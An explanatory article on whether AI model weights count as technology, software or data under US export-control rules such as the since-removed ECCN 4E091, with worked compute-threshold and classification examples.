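# How export controls and AI statutes classify model weights: software, technology or data

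## What model weights are and why their legal category matters

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A large language model's weights fill a file of hundreds of gigabytes or more, and anyone with a copy of that file, suitable computers and fairly ordinary software can run the model. Governments that want to keep the most capable AI models away from rivals, or to hold developers accountable for them, therefore often write rules about the weights.

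Most of those rules build on older ones that divide what they regulate into categories. Export-control law covers physical goods, software and "technology", which there means know-how about making or using an item. Data-protection law covers personal data. The EU AI Act, a newer statute, covers AI models and AI systems. Weights don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Unlike ordinary software, a weight file isn't written by a programmer, and a computer can't execute it on its own. An engineer can learn from reading a blueprint but would learn almost nothing from reading a weight file. Training data shapes every number in the file, yet the file is not a copy of that data in any ordinary sense. Officials and courts still have to classify weights, and their choice has considerable consequences.

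### The parts of a model

Take the smallest network worth the name, with two inputs and one output. It multiplies each input by a number and adds the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The formula is the *architecture*, the design of the operations and their order. The *weights* are w₁ and w₂. With weights of 0.5 and −1, the inputs 2 and 3 give −2. With weights of 3 and 1, the same inputs give 9. The formula and the *code* that computes it are the same in both cases. A large language model does similar arithmetic with hundreds of billions of weights in many layers.

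The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the rules on exporting civilian and dual-use items, needed an explanation of this kind when it first put weights on its control list, under the number ECCN 4E091. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) runs through the steps. Developers design an architecture and write it into code. At that point the outputs are "largely meaningless". Training then feeds in large quantities of data while optimisation algorithms adjust the weights, little by little, until the outputs improve. BIS concluded that the weights are the valuable part, because architectures and supporting code are often public already, or easier to reverse-engineer than a new set of weights is to train. (The same preamble describes AI models as "software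 programs", which is odd, given that BIS went on to list their weights as technology.)

A model's architecture, code and weights are each of little use alone. Another laboratory can read about an architecture in a paper and build on it, but still has to pay for the training. Training code adjusts the weights, and inference code loads the finished weights and runs inputs through them. Inference code is fairly generic. One free program can run dozens of different models, but it produces only noise without weights. The weights are arrays of numbers, and whoever holds them has to know where each array goes in the architecture. This is easy for a published model, because developers usually include a short configuration file with the weights. Someone who stole the weights of an unpublished model might have to reconstruct some of the design, which would take work but cost far less than training.

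Most people never handle model weights. They use a service through an app or a programming interface, and that service includes servers, user accounts, filters on inputs and outputs, and logs. The customer sends text and gets text back. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls or trusts, so the developer can refuse a customer, swap the model or switch it off. Once somebody else has the weights, the developer loses these controls over that copy. The new holder can run the model without the filters, and nobody can recall the copy.

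Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, while the developer of a *closed-weight* model keeps them to itself. The developer may still store copies of closed weights in more than one building or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that US developers may need to store their models at facilities abroad to serve foreign customers well.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. It changes the values of the weights but usually not the architecture or the code. Some methods also leave the original weights file unchanged and store the changes in a small additional file. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, while someone else might do it to remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but the customer of a closed-weight model can do so only if the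 developer offers it as a service.

Further training changes the numbers in a weights file, and so does quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Both raise the legal question of whether the result is still the same item. The 2025 rule expressly extends its classification to foreign-produced weights after further training, fine-tuning or quantisation, according to the text reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

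### An example model

An invented model makes it easier to compare the laws. It has 500 billion parameters, which for most of these laws is another word for weights, and it stores each one in 2 bytes:

500 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 10¹² bytes

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. Quantising the weights to half a byte each reduces the size to 250 gigabytes.

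The developer trained the model on 40 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Several laws set their thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and the usual estimate of that number is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Computing the output takes roughly 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4 more.

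This approximation holds for *dense* models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are *sparse*, meaning they send each token through only part of the network, so the estimate should count only the parameters used for each token. If the example model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would drop to 1.2 × 10²⁵, but the file would be the same size.

That difference can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk", its label for the most capable general-purpose models, above 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 US classification used 10²⁶. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists exemptions for open-weight models and for closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The dense version of the example model exceeds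 both thresholds, while the sparse version exceeds only the European one.

Fine-tuning takes far fewer operations than the original training. A run on one billion tokens would add about 3 × 10²¹ operations to the dense model, one forty-thousandth of the number used to train it originally. A law that counted only the operations used by whoever last changed the weights would miss nearly every fine-tuned copy of a very capable model.

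### What the category decides

Suppose a company in California owns the example model and keeps the weights closed. It copies the weights file to a data centre in Ireland. An engineer in its San Francisco office, an Indian citizen on a US work visa, opens the file to debug it. Customers in forty countries send the model questions. A year later, the company puts the weights on a public website.

Sending the copy to Ireland is an export if the weights are technology or software under the US rules, whether or not it needs a licence. If they are neither, those rules may not apply to the file at all. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that doesn't meet the definition of "technology" is outside the regulations, except for the rules on boycotts. Showing that the weights are only data could therefore settle the export-control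 question, but it would prompt a data-protection lawyer to ask whether anyone can recover people's personal details from the file.

US rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. The rule does not cover software in executable form. The company may therefore need to consider a licence before its own engineer opens the file if the weights are technology, but not, under this rule, if they are executable software.

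A control on access affects the customers, but a control on sending the weights file does not, because they receive text and no weights. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported that on 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

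The legal category also affects who owes the duty. Under US export law it is usually the exporter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out". Under the EU AI Act, one company can owe duties for a model and another for the product built around it. Under data-protection law, the duty falls on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which could be a business that only downloaded the weights.

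US export rules exclude published information and published software, so they stop covering the weights once the company has put them online for anyone to download and redistribute. Public release has less effect under other laws. The AI Act exempts open models from only some duties, and a privacy problem in the weights gets worse, if anything, when anyone can probe a copy.

### How a US export classification works

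Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Bureau of Industry and Security counts as "subject to the EAR" all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and certain foreign-made items that contain US content or depend on US technology, apart from exclusions such as the one for published material. An item can be subject to the EAR without anyone needing a licence for it. Licence requirements come from other parts of the regulations, usually the Commerce Control List.

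Items on the list are commodities, software or technology. Under the definitions the Bureau of Industry and Security applies, software is a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use or servicing of an item. A commodity is any other article, material or supply.

A computer built for advanced AI work is easy to classify. The machine falls under 4A090, software for it under 4D090, and the know-how behind it under 4E001. Weights are harder to classify because someone must first decide whether they are software, know-how or neither.

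Those codes are Export Control Classification Numbers, or ECCNs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains how to read them. The first digit is the category, from 0 to 9. The letter is the group: A for equipment and its parts, B for machines that make or test things, C for materials, D for software and E for technology.

The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, gives the example of 0A979, the code for police helmets and shields, which belong to category 0, for miscellaneous goods, and group A. In 4E091, the code for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. If BIS had regarded weights as software, the code would have begun with 4D. The last three digits indicate the type of control, with 000 to 099 reserved for national security, and the final digit is a sequential number.

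The code refers to an entry with a heading, a list of the items it covers, the licence requirements and the licence exceptions. The requirements list one or more reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability, and each reason corresponds to a column in a chart of countries. The exporter checks the destination against those columns to see whether a licence is needed. If it is, an exception may still allow the exporter to export without applying for one, provided certain conditions are met. The 2025 rule included an exception for model weights, available to companies from the United States and certain allied countries.

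Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as *EAR99*. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even low-technology consumer goods in this category may need a licence if they are going to an embargoed country, to an end user of concern or into a prohibited end use. Since BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, the closed weights of the example model belong in EAR99, assuming that they are software or technology and that no other entry describes them. In that case, the copy to Ireland would not ordinarily need a licence, though a copy to an embargoed country might well need one.

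BIS can also put an unlisted item under temporary control while it decides how to treat the item long term. Even then it has to choose a category, because the temporary series has one number for software (0D521), another for technology (0E521), and none for items that might be both.

Whether weights count as software or technology also matters abroad. Under the *de minimis* rules, a foreign product that contains controlled US material generally stays outside the EAR if that material makes up no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations. A company relying on this exclusion for software calculates the percentage and keeps a record. For technology, it must also file a one-time report with BIS first. Suppose BIS listed weights again and a Korean company fine-tuned a listed US model for resale. To use the exclusion, the company would need to file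 the report only if the weights were classified as technology. The exclusion would probably be of little use under either classification, because most of a fine-tuned model's value usually comes from the original weights.

### The main US instruments in December 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule, the usual name for the framework that created 4E091, took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until BIS rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about the use of US chips in foreign data centres. Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), confirms that the rescission also removed 4E091, while some provisions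 on chips survived.

The restrictions on Anthropic were much shorter-lived. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported partial relief on 26 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported the end of the restrictions four days later.

| Instrument | What it covers | Key dates | Status in December 2026 |
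|---|---|---|---|
| EAR and Commerce Control List | Commodities, software and technology | Amended often | In force, with no entry specifically for model weights |
| ECCN 4E091 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Weights of the most advanced closed-weight models | Effective 13 January 2025; non-enforcement announced May 2025 | Never enforced; removed 19 November 2026 |
| Export directive to Anthropic | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Issued 12 June 2026; partial relief 26 June | Lifted 30 June 2026 |
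| BIS rule on remote access | Advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad | Effective 19 November 2026 | In force as an interim rule; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

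## Weights as technology: the US classification of 2025

ECCN 4E091 placed model weights in the technology group of the Commerce Control List, alongside design data, process recipes and operating manuals. The entry no longer exists, but regulators writing any later control on weights will have to decide much the same questions, such as how to count the training behind a model and how to treat a model that someone else trains further.

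### Information about which item?

In the regulations, technology is information about something else. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the US Defense Department's export-control office, gives the definition as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing "of an item". The information can take any form. A note to the definition lists blueprints, formulae, tables and "models", though that last word presumably doesn't mean neural networks, since it appears among engineering drawings.

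SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, guidance from a US national laboratory, explains the main terms. Development covers everything before serial production, such as design research and prototypes. Production includes manufacture, assembly and testing. Use means running and maintaining the item. These terms are easy to apply to a jet engine, because the engine is the item and the drawings are the technology. They are harder to apply to weights, because someone must first identify the item.

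It is hard to treat the weights as technology for operating the model, though the model is the obvious candidate, because the weights are most of what people mean by "the model" and a thing isn't normally information about itself. Nobody can operate the model without the weights, but an engine is also necessary for its own operation, and no one would call it technology for that reason.

Treating the inference program as the item works better. The weights are then information that the program needs, much as a list of temperatures and timings is information for running a furnace. The word "necessary" is an awkward fit because inference programs are generic, so a particular weights file is necessary only to make a program behave like that particular model.

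Weights can also be information for developing the next model. A developer who fine-tunes a model starts from its weights, much as an engineer starts from an existing design. Fine-tuning fits "development" quite well, but most people who obtain weights only want to run them, and it would be strange if the file's classification depended on the recipient's plans.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) illustrated its concern about weapons with a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives non-experts protocols and troubleshooting. Nobody can read a protocol in the model's weights file, because it appears only when the model runs and writes it out. That text is a much better candidate for "technology" than the file, although one could argue that the weights are also information for producing a weapon.

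So the inference program is the most workable item of the four. Under the ordinary entries it still wouldn't have been enough. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces the rule that governs those entries: they control technology "required" for the development, production or use of items on the list. A free inference program isn't on the list. BIS got round this by naming the weights directly. The heading of 4E091 lists the parameters of certain models and mentions no item that they are information *about*. (An exporter might have argued that something outside the general definition can't belong in the technology group at all. Since BIS never enforced the entry, nobody had much reason to try.)

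### What the label changed

BIS gave no reason for choosing the technology group. In the preamble, it explains at length why weights need controlling and calls AI models "software programs", but introduces the new entry under the heading "AI Model Weights Technology Controls". The amended rules on classification requests, as reproduced by AGORA, also let an exporter ask BIS to confirm that "technology" falls outside 4E091.

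The two descriptions don't have to conflict. The preamble describes the program as a series of mathematical operations and the weights as numerical parameters within it that training adjusts. A complete model could then be a program, while its weights, taken alone, are information that the program uses. The drafters may have had this in mind, but they didn't say so explicitly.

One practical effect of classifying weights as technology concerned foreign staff, because the deemed-export rule covers technology but not executable software. BIS exempted certain foreign employees from the licence requirement for weights, which would have had little point if BIS had regarded the weights as executable software.

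By classifying weights as technology, BIS also avoided extending controls to the methods and code used to train them. Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing or producing the software listed in group 4D, and 4D001 covers software specially designed for the same purpose, each with a few named exceptions. If BIS had given weights a 4D number, a laboratory's training methods and training code could have come under control too, unless BIS had added a further exception. Neither entry extends in this way to items listed in group 4E, where BIS put weights. BIS left this know-how out even though, in the rule's preamble, it attributes part of closed models' lead over open ones to "proprietary algorithmic advances".

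### Counting the training

The heading of 4E091 covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a parameter is any value learned during training, including weights (numbers the network multiplies by) and biases (numbers it adds). The general definitions section of the EAR also gained an entry for "model weights", but it only referred back to 4E091.

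This definition excludes the code. It also excludes the architecture, because the network doesn't learn features such as the number of layers. The definition sets no minimum quantity of weights, so on its face it covers half of a weights file, or the small additional file that some fine-tuning methods produce, as long as the model those weights belong to is over the threshold.

The count covers the mathematical operations used in the original training and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not in collecting and cleaning the data. A technical note uses a single layer of a network to derive 6 operations per parameter for each piece of training data. This is the same formula that gave 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for the example model.

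BIS chose training operations because they were a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ because copies of weaker models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones, so controlling them would have achieved little. BIS added that government experts agreed the next generation of models would make dangerous activities significantly easier.

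A developer can get around a count of training operations by having a large model write training data for a smaller one, which then gains some of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the training. Another technical note addressed this for models that used unpublished data from a single data-generating model in more than 10 percent of their training operations. The developer had to add the operations used to generate the data and, if the data-generating model's weights were unpublished, all the operations used to train that model.

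Suppose the Californian company trains a successor with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, and the example model, with its weights still closed, generates 10 trillion of those tokens. That is a quarter of the data, well over 10 percent.

training the successor: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵

writing the data: 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.0 × 10²⁵

training the example model: 12 × 10²⁵

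total: 17.8 × 10²⁵ = 1.78 × 10²⁶

The successor's own training is less than half the threshold, but the total is well over it. If the company had published the example model's weights, that model's training would not have counted, and the total would have been 5.8 × 10²⁵.

The note made no distinction based on who owned the data-generating model. A customer who bought 10 trillion tokens of output from a closed model and trained on them would apparently have had to count the same way, even if they didn't know how many operations had gone into that model.

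### The two exclusions

Two notes excluded some models from the entry. Note 1 covered published weights and models derived from them, and Note 2 covered closed models less advanced than the leading open ones. Note 1 uses a figure from Note 2, so Note 2 comes first here.

Note 2 asks how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, using the most efficient published methods. Call that number *F*. A closed model trained with fewer than *F* operations was free. For a model trained from scratch with *T* operations in total, 4E091 therefore applied when

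T ≥ 10²⁶ and T ≥ F

In January 2025 Note 2 probably excluded no models. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so efficient methods would presumably have needed fewer than that to match the best open model. The ordinary threshold of 10²⁶ operations therefore applied, and the example model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, exceeded it.

If another laboratory, possibly in another country, publishes a much stronger model and *F* rises to 1.6 × 10²⁶, the example model falls below that figure. Its weights are then no longer controlled, even though they are still closed and unchanged. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download.

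*F* could rise but was not meant to fall. Better methods normally reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of capability, so a strict reading would have lowered *F* each time someone published one. Note 2 ruled this out to give exporters certainty.

The preamble describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the regulation compares the number of operations used in training. With *F* at 1.6 × 10²⁶, a laboratory that used secret methods to train a model better than every open one in 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would have been free to export it. A laboratory that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a mediocre model would have needed a licence. The first case is more worrying, given what BIS had written about proprietary methods.

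*F* would have been hard to work out in any case, because it depended on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" and then on an estimate of the training needed to match the resulting score. Exporters could classify their own models using any published BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise they could ask BIS for a classification.

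Note 1 began with the general rule that published weights are outside the EAR, "published" meaning roughly that anyone may have them and pass them on. It then dealt with closed models that developers build from open ones. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, points out that enough additional training could bring such a model under control. Let *B* be the operations behind the published model and *A* the operations added afterwards. The entry applied when

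B + A ≥ 10²⁶ and B + A ≥ F

and also

A > 2.5 × 10²⁵ or A > F/4, whichever limit is higher

The preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation gives it as 2.5 × 10²⁵. The regulation is binding, and its figure also makes more sense because it is exactly a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold. The fixed limit therefore matters only while *F* is below 10²⁶, since a quarter of *F* is higher than the limit above that point.

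With *F* at 1.6 × 10²⁶, the limit for added training is a quarter of that, or 4 × 10²⁵. Suppose the company publishes the example model, and a second firm fine-tunes it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and keeps the result closed. Note 1 exempts the new weights because the added training is under the limit. Note 2 exempts them too, because the total is only 1.5 × 10²⁶. If *B* were 1.5 × 10²⁶, the total would be 1.8 × 10²⁶, and only Note 1 would apply. A third firm that adds 5 × 10²⁵ operations to the example model exceeds the limit for added training, and its total of 1.7 × 10²⁶ exceeds *F*. It needs a licence to export its weights, unless it publishes them or qualifies for an exception.

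| Model, with *F* = 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Operations counted | Under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Example model, closed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No: below *F* |
| Example model, published | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No: published |
| Closed model made from the published one with 3 × 10²⁵ more | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No: little added training, and below *F* |
| Closed model made from the published one with 5 × 10²⁵ more | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Smaller closed successor, trained partly on the closed example model's text | 1.78 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
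| New closed model trained from scratch | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

### Where controlled weights could go

Weights under 4E091 needed a licence for every destination, including Canada. BIS explained that a single leak could be permanent, because anyone with basic equipment can copy a weights file and a terrorist group that obtained one might keep the model's full capabilities.

The treatment of licence applications depended on the recipient's headquarters. BIS listed the United States and eighteen other places: Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and eleven more European countries, Ireland among them. If the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters anywhere else, BIS would start from a presumption of denial. For the listed places the preamble promises a presumption of approval. (An earlier passage in the same preamble applies the presumption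 of denial to *every* application for weights. The regulation doesn't go that far.)

The new License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) would have spared many exporters from applying for a license. It let them send weights to companies headquartered in a listed place, even if the weights were going to an unlisted country, such as Singapore. The exception excluded Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

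The amendments that AGORA reproduces also attached security conditions to the exception. The weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. The facility had to meet a demanding US government standard for cloud security, vet anyone with unescorted access, run an insider-threat programme and have no windows in the core server areas.

One condition concerned how fast information could leave the building. If an interface's permitted output rate would let someone extract the weights in six months or less, the operator could provide access only through a narrow, well-defined API, a programming interface that accepts a limited set of requests. The example model's file is 10¹² bytes, and six months is about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds:

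10¹² ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is about half a megabit per second, less than an ordinary home connection. A busy chatbot service could easily send more than that in plain text, so the operator would have had to put nearly any commercial service behind such an API. Quantising the file to 250 gigabytes would lower the limit to about 16,000 bytes per second.

In the example, the copy to Ireland would have qualified for the exception if the data centre met these conditions, as would a copy to the same company's data centre in Singapore. A copy to a Singaporean company would not have qualified, so the exporter would have had to apply for a licence, subject to a presumption of denial.

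The Indian engineer in San Francisco could also have gone on working. The licence requirement didn't apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of a company if the company or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a listed place. A short-term visitor to the same office might not have counted as such an employee. If the engineer had worked in the San Francisco branch of an Indian-owned company headquartered in India, the exemption would not have applied, because India was not on the list.

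### Training abroad, cloud providers and customers

A control on exports from the United States would not have covered a comparable model that a foreign company trained in its own country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore used a *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. BIS had already used such rules for chips. For weights, it treated a foreign data centre as a plant and the advanced chips in it as a major component of that plant. If those chips were on the US control list and subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), any 4E091 weights produced there were also subject to the EAR.

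Under the 2025 classification, a company in the United Arab Emirates that trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in Abu Dhabi, on US-controlled chips, would have needed a US licence to sell a copy to a firm in Egypt, even if nobody in the transaction was American and the file never entered the United States. BIS would have presumed denial. Fine-tuning the weights afterwards on unlisted chips would not have removed the licence requirement, because the model would have stayed subject to the EAR.

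A cloud provider in the United States rents out chips, and the customer trains a model on them and leaves with the weights. If the customer is the US subsidiary of a foreign company, giving it the weights in the United States may not be an export, but the subsidiary can then send them to its parent. BIS added number 28 to its list of "red flags" to cover this case. BIS advised providers helping to train a 4E091 model for a company with headquarters outside the listed places to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was needed. A red flag is guidance about when to be suspicious and creates no licence requirement of its own, but BIS warned that a provider might aid and abet a violation.

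The preamble says that the rule imposed no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs. It presents this as an advantage of controlling where weights are stored, because people around the world could use a model without holding a copy. The security guidelines for approved data centres said that API access would be prohibited only if the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the country.

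This matched BIS's older practice. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that BIS had repeatedly advised that no export occurs when foreigners use software on a US server, if they can't download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. The example company's customers in forty countries receive only text, so under that advice no export occurs unless the text contains controlled technology.

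### Why open weights stayed free

BIS left open-weight models out partly because its general rules already exclude published material. It also defended the exclusion on policy grounds, arguing that open weights let small research groups study safety and build defences against cyberattacks, and let governments and independent researchers examine the risks. Small companies using open models, it added, had built many of the best translation applications. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the dangers for the time being, but promised to keep watching.

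The argument rested on two claims about the state of the field. BIS judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, and it knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. A rough check supports the claim about operations as of January 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open-weight models then available, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

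6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is a little over a third of the threshold. The claim is less certain to hold at the end of 2026. A dense open model with a trillion parameters would pass 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens, which is a plausible amount of data. But many of the largest open models are sparse, and one that used 50 billion parameters per token would need more than 330 trillion tokens to pass it. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a model exceeds the threshold, and developers don't always publish the other numbers needed to work it out.

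An open model above the compute threshold would still have fallen outside 4E091, because Note 1 excluded all published weights. But it would have weakened BIS's case for not controlling open models, and it would probably have raised *F*, exempting more closed models from control.

### The end of the entry and the position now

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and US allies, and notes that BIS promised a replacement without settling what it would contain. The firm says that, until the formal rescission, it was unclear which parts of the rule still mattered, particularly those that only codified earlier BIS guidance.

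The rule that finally removed 4E091 was unusual in that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Bureau explains in a footnote that, under Executive Order 14434, "Super Intelligence" and "SI" now replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Only the wording has changed. An "SI semiconductor" is what the 2025 rule would have called an AI chip, and the term does not indicate how capable a model is.

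The new rule focuses on computing power. It restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models. BIS kept the 2025 rule's worldwide reach over certain foreign-made chips but kept nothing comparable for weights. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items in 4E091, so it has no effect without that entry.

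An exporter with closed weights now has to go back to the general definitions. If the weights are technology, the exporter must then determine whether they are "required" for developing, producing or using something else on the control list. The regulations limit "required" to the know-how specifically responsible for the performance or function that put the item on the list. A general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to qualify, but a narrow model could. If a manufacturer trains a small network to set the controls of a listed chipmaking machine, and the machine can't reach its controlled performance without the network, those weights look much more like a process recipe than a chatbot's do. An existing entry for the machine's technology might well cover them, however few operations the training took.

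If no entry fits, weights that count as technology or software fall into EAR99 and ordinarily need no licence. The example company could send its file to the Singaporean firm across the street from its data centre without applying to BIS or meeting the 2025 security conditions, unless the buyer or its plans triggered a separate restriction.

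## Weights as software: whether they count as a program

An exporter who doubts that a weights file is technology still has to consider whether it is software. The US regulations define software more narrowly than most people use the word. Weights are downloaded, sit on a disk beside the code that loads them, and let a computer do things it couldn't do before, so most people would call them software, and lawyers often do too. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a student note in a Berkeley law journal, counts the 2025 rule on weights among existing "AI software controls", although BIS had listed weights as technology.

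### Software, program, source code and object code

The US Bureau of Industry and Security defines *software* as one or more programs or microprograms. A *program* is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into executable form. A *microprogram* is a sequence of more elementary instructions kept in special storage.

The regulations also distinguish source code from object code. *Source code* is a "convenient expression" of one or more processes that a programming system can turn into executable form. *Object code* is the executable form, after compiling. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains that a programmer types source code in a text editor, and a compiler turns it into a file of instructions for the processor. Buyers of ordinary desktop applications get the object code and usually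 never see the source.

Whether weights are software therefore depends mostly on whether a file of learned numbers contains a "sequence of instructions".

### The argument that weights are a program

Take a network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. It adds them, subtracts a learned number *b*, and outputs 1 if the result is above zero:

x₁ + x₂ − b > 0

When *b* is 1.5, the network outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". When *b* is 0.5, one input of 1 is enough, so it computes "or". The code is the same in both cases, whereas a programmer would ordinarily have to write a different instruction to make this change. On this view, training is a way of writing programs, and the weights are the resulting program.

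A processor can't execute weights without an inference program to load them, but this doesn't by itself rule them out as software. A Python script is also text that another program has to read and carry out, and it is clearly software, since the definition includes anything convertible into executable form.

Supporters of this view can also point out that developers ship weights like software, with version numbers, licences and updates. This is weaker evidence, because the maps in a car's navigation system also come with version numbers and updates, even though they are not programs.

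### The argument that they are not

The inference program supplies every step of the computation, and a weights file, unlike a Python script, lists none. In a dense model, the program performs the same multiplications and additions in the same order whatever the weights are, so changing a weight changes only the answer. In this respect weights resemble the tax table that a payroll program looks up, which can be replaced to change everyone's pay without writing a new program.

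Sparse models are harder to classify because some of their weights determine which parts of the network process each token, which is closer to what a programmer does with an "if" statement. But the code still contains the instruction to compare the scores those weights produce and pick the highest.

The words "convertible into" do little to make weights count as a program. A Python script needs only a standard interpreter to run, but an engineer who has the weights without the architecture can't compile them into anything, because the file doesn't describe the process that uses them.

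Another definition in the same list points the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "user-accessible programmability" as the ability to insert, modify or replace programs by means other than rewiring or setting controls, "including entry of parameters". Entering parameters is thus something other than changing a program. (The drafters presumably had dials and settings in mind, and the term matters only for a few kinds of equipment such as robots, so this is a hint and no more.)

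The wording of the general definition better supports the view that weights alone are not a program. The opposing argument is right about what weights do, but it would also classify as software every settings file that strongly influences a program's behaviour. BIS could still write a specific rule naming weights in a software entry, much as it named them in a technology entry in 2025.

### From a bare file to a chip

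Whether weights count as software can depend on the form in which the example company hands over its model. A file containing just the weights holds arrays of numbers with their names and sizes. It contains no instructions, so it is probably not software.

Some formats, such as ONNX, also store the list of operations that connect the arrays. Such a file describes a process step by step, and standard tools can convert it into a form a computer can execute. It therefore comes close to the definition of a program, with the weights as constants inside it. Because that definition is built around instructions, adding a small description of the operations to a terabyte of numbers could move the file into another legal category, even though the description may already be public and adds little to what a recipient can do.

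A developer can also pack the weights and an inference program into a single executable file. That file plainly contains software, but packaging doesn't turn the weights into a list of instructions, and anyone can extract them. If an entry named weights, as 4E091 did, an exporter could hardly avoid it by attaching a free program.

Under a literal reading of "program", the same weights could count as software in one file format and as something else in another, which would make little sense. Many developers used to share weights in Python's "pickle" format, which stores a short series of commands for rebuilding the arrays, so strictly speaking those files do contain a sequence of instructions. Newer formats leave the commands out because attackers could hide harmful ones among them.

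A compiler can also translate a model into machine code for a particular chip. A weight may then appear inside an instruction, such as "multiply by 0.5", and the model's weights are part of the resulting object code. A manufacturer could instead build the weights into the chip's circuits, which leaves no program or file to classify. The chip is a commodity and is classified largely by its technical performance.

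### What would follow if weights were software

Whether the weights resembled source code or object code would matter for the Indian engineer in San Francisco, because the deemed-export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) covers source code "but not object code".

Weights resemble object code in that training turns code and data that people can inspect into a machine-generated file that they can't read, which is a little like compiling. But weights resemble source code in that engineers often modify them, through fine-tuning, whereas they rarely edit object code. Weights also need further processing before a processor can act on them, as source code does.

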